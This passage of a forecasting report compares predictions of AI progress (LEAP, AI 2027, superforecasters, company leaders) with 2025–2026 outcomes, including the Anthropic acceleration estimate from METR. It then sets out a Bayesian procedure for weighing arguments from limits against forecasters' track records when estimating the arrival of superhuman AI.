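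One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a probability of 60%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

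In September 2026, about a year after the panel answered, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude followed in November. An expert who gave a 60% chance by 2040 wasn't wrong, since the event happened before the deadline. Forecasts with nearer deadlines were a harder test. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer on the panel who was more optimistic than most of its members, had given a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. He reports this in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with outcomes.

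LEAP also shows how easily people misread a forecast. It asked experts to predict what share of panelists would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and the forecast was 23%. News reports about the panel often cited this figure, and many readers, including Wladawsky-Berger, took it as the experts' probability that rapid progress would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its own account after readers pointed out the difference, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

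The two questions can have very different answers. For example, an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% to LEAP's question while giving rapid progress no chance.

### What AI researchers expected

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd, but AI did so 28 years earlier.

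A median date of 2054 means even odds of a solution by then, so the researchers had not ruled out an early one. If the chance were the same every year, those odds would imply roughly a 4% chance by November 2026. The result was therefore a serious surprise, but a less extreme one than the 28-year gap suggests.

Surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. If so, AI researchers as a whole would probably have given an even later date.

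The same review describes how much the answers depend on wording. In a 2023 survey, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047. The median date for the "full automation of labor," which sounds like nearly the same milestone, was more than 69 years later. Quoting only one of these dates can make the same researchers look either bold or extremely cautious.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

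Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of actual progress. He found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace, superforecasters and the public most of all. The table gives the main examples. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

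| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
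| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most panelists', so those panelists' errors were even larger than Todd's. Even the optimists expected programming scores to rise slowly. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

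Todd attributes his errors partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, so a small rise near zero can be as much progress as a large one in the middle. If the odds of a correct answer double every six months, a score of 2% becomes 4% after six months, 25% after two years and 84% after four. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 18% after four years. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected both mistakes, around the end of 2025.

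Forecasts made only a year ahead did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results of a survey with scores at the end of that year, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, add the figure for SWE-bench Verified:

| Benchmark | Task | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | very difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
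| OSWorld | simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in software | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath but overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Their forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half. They were different people from those in the 2022 tournament, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that people who follow AI can predict a year of progress fairly well, and that the serious underestimates came over longer periods or where AI did something new.

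Mathematics was the clearest case of something new. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict major results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called that forecast "pure fantasy."

Forecasters have also misjudged AI's progress in their own field. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people at forecasting social and political events, and he suspected that they were the wrong tool for it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that they were close to the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July 2026 that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human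 forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville was probably right about the models of 2025, but his doubt that language models would work for forecasting lasted less than a year.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Leaders of AI companies have often been wrong in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had graded five of its eleven:

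| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | correct |
| Geoffrey Hinton: AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 | missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI: AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | missed |

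The ledger's 20% success rate is not a fair estimate of how reliable such people are, because it covers only five forecasts and the site deliberately chooses the loudest ones. Todd looked at company leaders' forecasts more broadly and found them only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

Missing a date by a year matters more for some forecasts than for others. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei seems to have been right about the trend but to have expected it too soon, at least within his own industry. Musk's forecast comes closest to describing superhuman AI, and what he predicted did not arrive in 2025 or the eleven months after. The LEAP experts were right to expect less than company leaders did, though many of their own forecasts were too low.

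*AI 2027*, a scenario that the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a more detailed example of optimism. In it, companies automate first their programming and then the rest of AI research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It includes dozens of figures so that people can check it.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, AI 2027, and concluded that quantitative progress had been running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For each quantity, they compared the actual rate of change with the scenario's. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading companies did in the scenario. Its annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the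 $18 billion predicted.

They raised the figure to 75% in July. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. Revenue has since moved well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual revenue at about $65 billion.

The scenario was too fast overall, but it has been more accurate than most forecasts from its time, and Todd ranks it among the best. The score depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. More importantly, the grades so far cover only the part of the scenario in which existing trends continue. The leap to superintelligence depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, which is not due until 2027.

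Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or total employment by now. This record is better evidence about transformative AGI than about superhuman AI, which could exist for some time before it affected national statistics. Businesses take time to reorganize, and a new system may be expensive or scarce.

Forecasters who have usually been too cautious about AI may turn out to have been too optimistic about revenue. Todd's median forecast was that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year, a rate that had hardly changed in two months.

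### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than its other forecasters, forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026, his median was late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, his median had moved to November 2027.

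His colleagues were less confident. In August, Eli Lifland's median for the same event was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

In November the whole group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This matches this report's definition of superhuman AI, so these are among the most direct forecasts of it.

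Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, also brought forward its expected date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. He links the new forecasts to signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

The AI Futures Project's biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic. METR had studied the company for eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, using about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

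If AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up is about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A result that surprising is a reason both to change the forecast and to check the measurement, which has several weaknesses.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers in the index, Anthropic's acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If 1.4 is closer to the truth and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising.

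Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it, saying the information was confidential and could help competitors. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) adds that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report.

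Cotra suggests that the claim implies about a tenfold increase in researchers' effective labor, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed. Computation also contributes to progress, so doubling overall progress through better software alone means finding software improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers need computers for their experiments too. If labor and experiments matter equally, effective labor has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Her estimate is higher because the easiest discoveries come first.

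Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study published in February found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, while staff in Anthropic's internal survey in April reported a fourfold gain on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Models improved between the study and the survey, and METR thought its result was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Even so, the difference is too large to treat self-reports as conclusive.

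METR is still a better source than a company's own announcement. It took no payment from Anthropic, disclosed the redactions, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI is part of the reason. The public evidence for the exact size of the effect is much weaker, and the forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on that size.

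Lifland and colleagues support their forecasts with several calculations. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for AI that can replace the best researchers, and their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. These results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several start from the same report or from data from the same company. The revisions are also new forecasts, so they can't count as successes until their dates arrive.

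### What these questions measure

Most of the AI forecasts graded so far concern benchmark scores and revenue. Benchmarks suit forecasting tournaments because they have exact scores and dates. But they favor tasks whose answers a computer can check, and those tasks are only part of what superhuman AI would have to do. AI did worst on the Remote Labor Index when its scores on mathematics and programming tests were already rising quickly.

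A superforecaster could therefore have been wrong about MATH and still be right that superhuman AI is far away. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 weaken that defense but don't remove it, because a computer can check a proof but not most professional judgments.

The errors are also fewer than they appear. All four AI surprises in the 2022 tournament happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Someone who gave rapid improvement a 10% chance could miss all four at once, so these misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The later underestimates of FrontierMath, programming and revenue all come from the same few years, when spending on computing was growing very quickly, so they don't show what happens if that growth stops.

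The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views on risks by 2100. If short-term accuracy made people better at judging long-term risks, the most accurate participants might have agreed with one another about those risks, but they didn't.

The tournament's remaining questions include one much closer to the subject, which is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

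## How to weigh an argument from limits against a forecasting record

By late 2026, a forecaster has two kinds of evidence that are hard to compare. One is an argument from limits, which may imply a probability as low as 1% for superhuman AI by some date. The other is the record of how earlier arguments of this kind turned out and how well the people on each side have forecast AI. A standard rule of probability can combine them.

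### The probability inside an argument and outside it

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this rule to safety reports that give tiny probabilities of catastrophe. A report's figure is the probability *if its reasoning is right*, but its readers need the probability overall. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

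Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The reader's overall estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Now let X be the arrival of superhuman AI by the end of 2036. Suppose an argument from limits gives this a 1% probability. The forecaster is 80% sure that the argument is sound and would otherwise say 30%. The overall probability is

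0.01 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 6.8%.

If the forecaster is 25% sure that the argument is sound, the total probability is about 23%. The total is below 5% only if the forecaster is more than about 86% sure. Lowering the argument's own figure from 1% to one in a billion would reduce the total only from 6.8% to 6% for a forecaster who is 80% sure that the argument is sound.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* states this as a general rule: someone who is 99% sure of an argument can let it reduce a probability by at most a factor of a hundred. Its most extreme example is a creationist calculation that puts the odds against a living cell forming by chance at 10<sup>4,478,296</sup> to one. The arithmetic may be correct, but the creationist assumed that 60,000 proteins came together at random, which is not how evolution works, and left out the chance that this assumption was wrong.

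A flaw could push the estimate either way, so the true figure might be even lower than 1%. But Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already very low, almost any alternative is higher, and that the reverse holds for estimates close to 100%.

Lotteries are an exception. Even someone who misunderstands how a lottery with a billion players works has no more reason to expect Bob to win than any other player, so one in a billion is still the right probability. Human fallibility therefore doesn't rule out all extreme probabilities. *Advancing Certainty* mocks the common test of imagining a million equally confident statements and asking how many would be wrong. Making one every ten seconds would take months without sleep, and the speaker would make mistakes from exhaustion, which is no reason to doubt a single careful claim. But a very low probability for superhuman AI by 2036 needs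 an argument, which may be wrong, because the event isn't one of a billion equally likely outcomes.

Ord and colleagues point out that their own reasoning could also be wrong. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that the correction is a mistake and the 1% should stand ends up at 3.9%, halfway between 1% and 6.8%.

### Estimating whether the argument is sound

A single number for soundness is hard to judge, so Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The *theory* is the general science behind the argument, the *model* applies that science to the case, and the *calculation* works out the answer. Treating mistakes in the calculation as independent of the other two, they write

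P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for tracking asteroids but not for describing electrons in an atom.

In an argument from limits, the theory might be thermodynamics, and the model might assume that human-level intelligence needs as much computation as a simulated brain. With 95% confidence in the theory, 85% in the model and 99% in the calculation, the chance that all three are right is their product, 80%. If confidence in the model is only 50%, that chance falls to 47%, and the probability of superhuman AI by 2036 rises from 6.8% to about 16%. Near certainty about the theory makes little difference when the model is doubtful, because the whole argument can't be more reliable than its weakest part.

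All three parts fail more often than people might expect:

- **Calculation.** Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on getting it right. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.
- **Model.** In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They understood the underlying physics well.
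- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the physics of heat flow to argue that the planet was only 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth. The true age is about 4.5 billion years.

Kelvin's case is especially relevant because one of the best physicists of the time was arguing from a physical limit. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They treat this as a minimum rate of serious error, since many flaws never lead to a retraction. Arguments about the future of AI seldom get that much scrutiny, and nobody can test most of them by experiment.

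### Learning from similar arguments

Past cases provide a second estimate of soundness. The simplest method starts by treating every possible success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* sound arguments and *f* unsound ones, the expected rate is

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, the simplest case of a beta-binomial model. It adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. If a forecaster finds ten earlier arguments from limits and judges three of them sound, the expected rate is 4/12, or 33%, and the probability of superhuman AI by 2036 becomes about 20%.

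Someone who has studied the new argument closely and found it convincing can start with more imaginary cases, such as eight successes and two failures. After the same ten real cases, the expected rate is 11/20, or 55%, which gives about 14%. Ten cases can't establish the rate precisely, but the forecaster needs only its expected value, because the total is proportional to it.

The result depends heavily on which cases the forecaster counts. These examples use invented numbers:

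| Cases counted | Sound | Unsound | Expected soundness | Superhuman AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten arguments about the limits of AI | 3 | 7 | 33% | 20% |
| The same ten, plus 20 claims that follow directly from laws such as conservation of energy | 23 | 7 | 75% | 8% |
| Only five arguments that stretched a result about one design to cover all designs | 0 | 5 | 14% | 26% |

The second row makes arguments from limits look too reliable. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines with no further premise, so its success is little evidence for an argument that needs a disputed step from physics to intelligence. The third row would be an unfair comparison for an argument that doesn't generalize from one design. A forecaster should choose cases that share the new argument's weakest step, and do so before checking how they turned out. A list drawn from memory will also contain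 too many famous blunders.

A correct conclusion also doesn't show that the argument for it was sound. Everyone who said that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by 2000 was right, including those with bad reasons. In the running example, an unsound argument still has a 70% chance of reaching the right conclusion about 2036. If nine out of ten similar arguments reach the right conclusion, the share that are sound, *a*, satisfies

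0.99*a* + 0.70(1 − *a*) = 0.90,

which gives 69%. Dated predictions of "not yet" can therefore have an excellent record even when many of the arguments behind them are poor.

### What to believe if the argument fails

The calculation also needs the probability of superhuman AI if the argument is unsound, which so far has only been assumed to be 30%. This should be the probability a forecaster would give after finding a fatal flaw in the argument. Using forecasts from people who already accept the argument would count the argument twice.

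One approach ignores nearly everything about AI except how long people have been trying to build it. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only yearly updates on how much effort was going into the field and whether it had succeeded. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This is close to superhuman AI, but with a limit on cost.

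If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1.5% chance of AGI in the next year after 65 years without it. But the rule is absurdly optimistic at the start. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that in 1956 the rule would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten.

Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower figure, usually 1 in 300. This comes from comparisons with other ambitious technologies that scientists have tried to build and with inventions that transformed work. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(300 + *n*), and the chance of success within *m* years is

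*m* / (299 + *n* + *m*).

With 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 years left until 2036, the probability is 4.2%. But counting effort by calendar years ignores how quickly effort is growing. Davidson's central estimate is 8% based on percentage increases in total research time, and 15% based on percentage increases in the computation used for the largest systems. Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 is 8%, with a plausible range of 1–18%.

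The failure to build AGI so far is weaker evidence than it may seem. In this framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone had tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Assigning an initial 20% chance that AGI is impossible lowers the calendar-year estimate only from 4.2% to 3.2%. Treating AGI as a combination of independent achievements raises the estimate slightly, provided the chance of success in the first 100 years stays the same, because it moves probability from the early decades to later ones.

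Six more years without success and a nearer deadline reduce the calendar-year figure to 10/379, or 2.6%, as of the end of 2026. But a forecaster who isn't isolated knows far more than that figure takes into account. In 2022 Epoch AI listed ignoring AI's actual abilities as a weakness that made Davidson's near-term figures too high, since the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Ignoring those abilities now makes the figures too low, and someone who knows about the mathematical proofs of 2026 and the recent rise in completed freelance work has good reason to give a probability above 8%.

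A commenter on the forum version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, rejected the method altogether, objecting that a "first trial" at AGI isn't a clear enough event to have a sensible probability and calling the result useless. The reply was that the result depends mostly on the comparison with other technologies, not on the assumption of identical trials. That is fair, but it also means that people who choose different comparisons will get different answers.

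Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, considers a related worry, that the claim is too wild to believe without overwhelming evidence. He suggests turning this reaction into a starting probability. If someone says their startup will be the next Google, for example, the obvious starting probability is the tiny share of startups that have done anything similar.

For AI, Karnofsky tries several starting points, including Davidson's. A skeptic can also argue that a sudden transformation would be unusual because the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable basis for extra doubt about dates up to 2036, but notes that growth sped up over much longer periods. The economic argument also applies better to transformative AGI than to superhuman AI. Karnofsky concludes that careful estimates for this century don't face an enormous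 burden of proof.

Both sides also bear the burden of proof. A forecaster needs as much evidence to lower a probability from 30% to 1% as to raise it from 70% to 99%.

Trend extrapolation usually gives higher figures than these comparisons. It has a respectable record, since individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it across all their questions. Technology trends can also last partly because companies plan around them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes Gordon Moore's remark that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." The same review rates growth in computing and investment as highly robust signals, but gives a low rating to specific predictions of when AGI will arrive. A trend in test scores doesn't show which score would count as superhuman AI.

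A forecaster could reach 30% by combining these approaches. Suppose the forecaster gives a one-in-six chance that some argument for early arrival is sound, and thinks superhuman AI by 2036 is 80% likely if so. If not, the forecaster gives 20%, which is above Davidson's range because AI has improved so much since 2020. The total is 80% × 1/6 + 20% × 5/6 = 30%. The next table shows how much the choice matters when the argument from limits gives 1%.

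| Chance that the argument from limits is sound | 8% if it fails | 30% if it fails | 60% if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 13% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 16% | 31% |
| 25% | 6.3% | 23% | 45% |

People who agree about an argument from limits can therefore give probabilities of superhuman AI that differ by a factor of five. A second argument lowers the probability further if it is independent of the first. If each argument is 80% likely to be sound, and either alone would reduce the probability to 1%, the chance that both fail is 4% and the overall probability of superhuman AI is 2.2%. But if both arguments assume that software will stop improving, they may fail together, and the overall probability could stay close to 6.8%.

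### How much a better record should count

The forecasters' records help to decide whom to believe about that fallback figure. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave the actual outcomes of all four AI questions higher probabilities than superforecasters did. The ratio of the two probabilities, called a Bayes factor, measures how strongly an outcome favors one group over the other. For the MATH benchmark, the experts gave the result 21.4% and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%, a factor of 2.3 in the experts' favor. The factors for the other questions are about 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Mathematical Olympiad.

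Their product is about 65. Someone who began with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would then be 98% sure it was the experts.

This is far too confident, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models lay behind all four results, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the experts had given such progress a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%, and that it made all four results nearly certain. The outcome would then favor the experts by a factor of only 2.5, and adding another 20 benchmarks to the tournament would not have changed that factor.

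*AI forecasting two years in* reports that an earlier group of forecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH and MMLU, with the true results far out in the upper tail of their forecasts. The experts whom the essay's author consulted had underestimated progress too. When separate groups err in the same direction, it suggests that a single surprise caused all the errors.

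A rule of thumb from survey statistics gives a rough correction. If *n* pieces of evidence have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent pieces. With ρ = 0.5, the four questions are worth 1.6. Their typical Bayes factor is 2.8, and 2.8<sup>1.6</sup> is about 5. The correlation is a guess, but any plausible value leaves the evidence with the weight of one or two questions, for a total factor of roughly 3 to 8. Starting from even odds, that makes a forecaster 74–89% sure that the experts had the better view of AI progress.

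Even this applies only to short-term progress in language models, since the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Success at forecasting benchmarks is also doubtful evidence of accuracy on distant questions, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on risks by 2100.

Short-term accuracy may still be relevant despite this finding. Thirty-eight questions, only some of them about AI, are a noisy measure of skill, and the long-term questions concerned catastrophes, not the arrival of superhuman AI. But nobody has shown a connection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give knowledge of AI relative to skill at forecasting.

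*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, barely moved either group toward the other. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, an earlier proposal for such tournaments, warned that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

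A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the chance that the short-term record carries over at all. Suppose it is 30%. If the record does carry over, the experts deserve 84% of the weight, using the factor of 5. If it doesn't, each group deserves half. The experts' overall share is then

0.3 × 84% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 60%.

One question in the tournament was whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%, giving the experts 60% of the weight gives 5.8%, and favoring them by the naive factor of 65 would give nearly 9%. The forecasts are four years old, so none of these figures is a good estimate now, but the example shows that a few benchmark results should shift a long-term forecast only modestly.

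The Bostrom question will also provide much stronger evidence if the answer is yes than if it is no. A yes would favor the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favor the superforecasters by 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. It would take about ten independent results of the second kind to outweigh the MATH result alone. Skeptics who give low probabilities are usually right, but each year without the predicted event is only slight evidence that their forecasts are better than a forecast of 9%.

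### What a skeptic can reply

A skeptic can fairly insist on the same discount for arguments that superhuman AI will arrive soon. Suppose a forecaster would put the probability of superhuman AI by 2030 at 90% if such an argument is sound and 10% if it isn't, and gives the argument a 40% chance of being sound. The overall probability is then 42%. The forecasts for 2027 that followed METR's report on Anthropic need this discount because they depend on a speed-up that METR could estimate only roughly.

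Arguments for early arrival can also raise the fallback figure, as they did in the earlier example, from 20% to 30%. A skeptic who gives them no weight would use 20%. With an argument from limits that is 80% likely to be sound, the total would then be 4.8%. This is lower than the estimate using 30%, but still above the 1% that the argument itself implies.

The record may also reflect unusual years. The experts' forecasts looked good while the computation used to train the largest models grew about fourfold a year, and trends that depend on such growth may not continue after it ends. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI found that a year-ahead survey for 2025 was fairly accurate on most benchmarks, so the errors of 2022 aren't a reason to add a fixed correction to every later forecast.

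The skeptic's best reply may be that doing well on benchmarks isn't the same as having general ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. The review adds that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains. This objection weakens any inference from the tournament to superhuman AI, though it applies less to the mathematical proofs of 2026.

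These replies all justify adjusting less for the forecasting record, but they don't restore confidence in an argument from limits. For example, if benchmarks are poor evidence of general ability, they can't be used to show that it is far away.

### Probability and decisions

How likely superhuman AI is and what to do about it are separate questions. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $50 billion of harm if superhuman AI arrived by 2036. On average, the spending pays off if the probability of arrival is above 2%. If the government assumes the argument from limits is sound and puts the probability at 1%, the expected benefit is $0.5 billion, which is less than the cost. If it allows for a flaw in the argument and the probability rises to 6.8%, the expected benefit is $3.4 billion, and preparing is worthwhile. The government would have to be about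 97% sure that the argument was sound to justify not preparing.

A company might instead consider a $1 billion investment that returns $3 billion if superhuman AI arrives by 2036 and nothing if it doesn't. The break-even probability is 33%. The company should decline at 1%, 6.8% or the fallback figure of 30%, so it doesn't need to settle whether the argument is sound.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that a larger possible disaster justifies precautions at a lower probability. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that people have to work with rough estimates when doing nothing is itself a choice. The usual objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand action by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that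 the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Ord and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a more trivial example. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no more reason to expect disaster from dropping it than from holding it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

Preparing too early also has drawbacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that premature regulation can favor large companies and discourage research, and that these losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never made. It recommends measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as training government staff to evaluate AI systems. More burdensome measures that make sense only if AGI arrives soon should depend on the evidence for early arrival.

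High stakes can justify acting on a 5% probability, but they don't make the event more likely. A forecaster who adjusts the number to encourage caution or discourage panic makes the reader's decision for them and hides the reason.

### A procedure for forecasters

1. Write down the event and the date precisely enough for a stranger to judge the outcome. Vague wording is a particular problem for long-range forecasts, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains.
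2. Estimate the probability of the event on the assumption that the argument from limits is completely sound.
3. Estimate the soundness of its theory, model and calculation, and multiply the three. Check the result against past arguments that had the same weakest step.
4. Estimate the probability if the argument is unsound, using comparisons with other technologies, current trends and the views of people with good records. Discount arguments for early arrival in the same way, and count evidence with a common cause only once.
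5. Combine the figures with the formula, then change each one within a reasonable range. If one of them dominates the answer, spend the remaining time on that one.
6. Record in advance what would change the estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or that automates more than half of AI research.
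7. Bring in the costs of being wrong only after settling on a probability.
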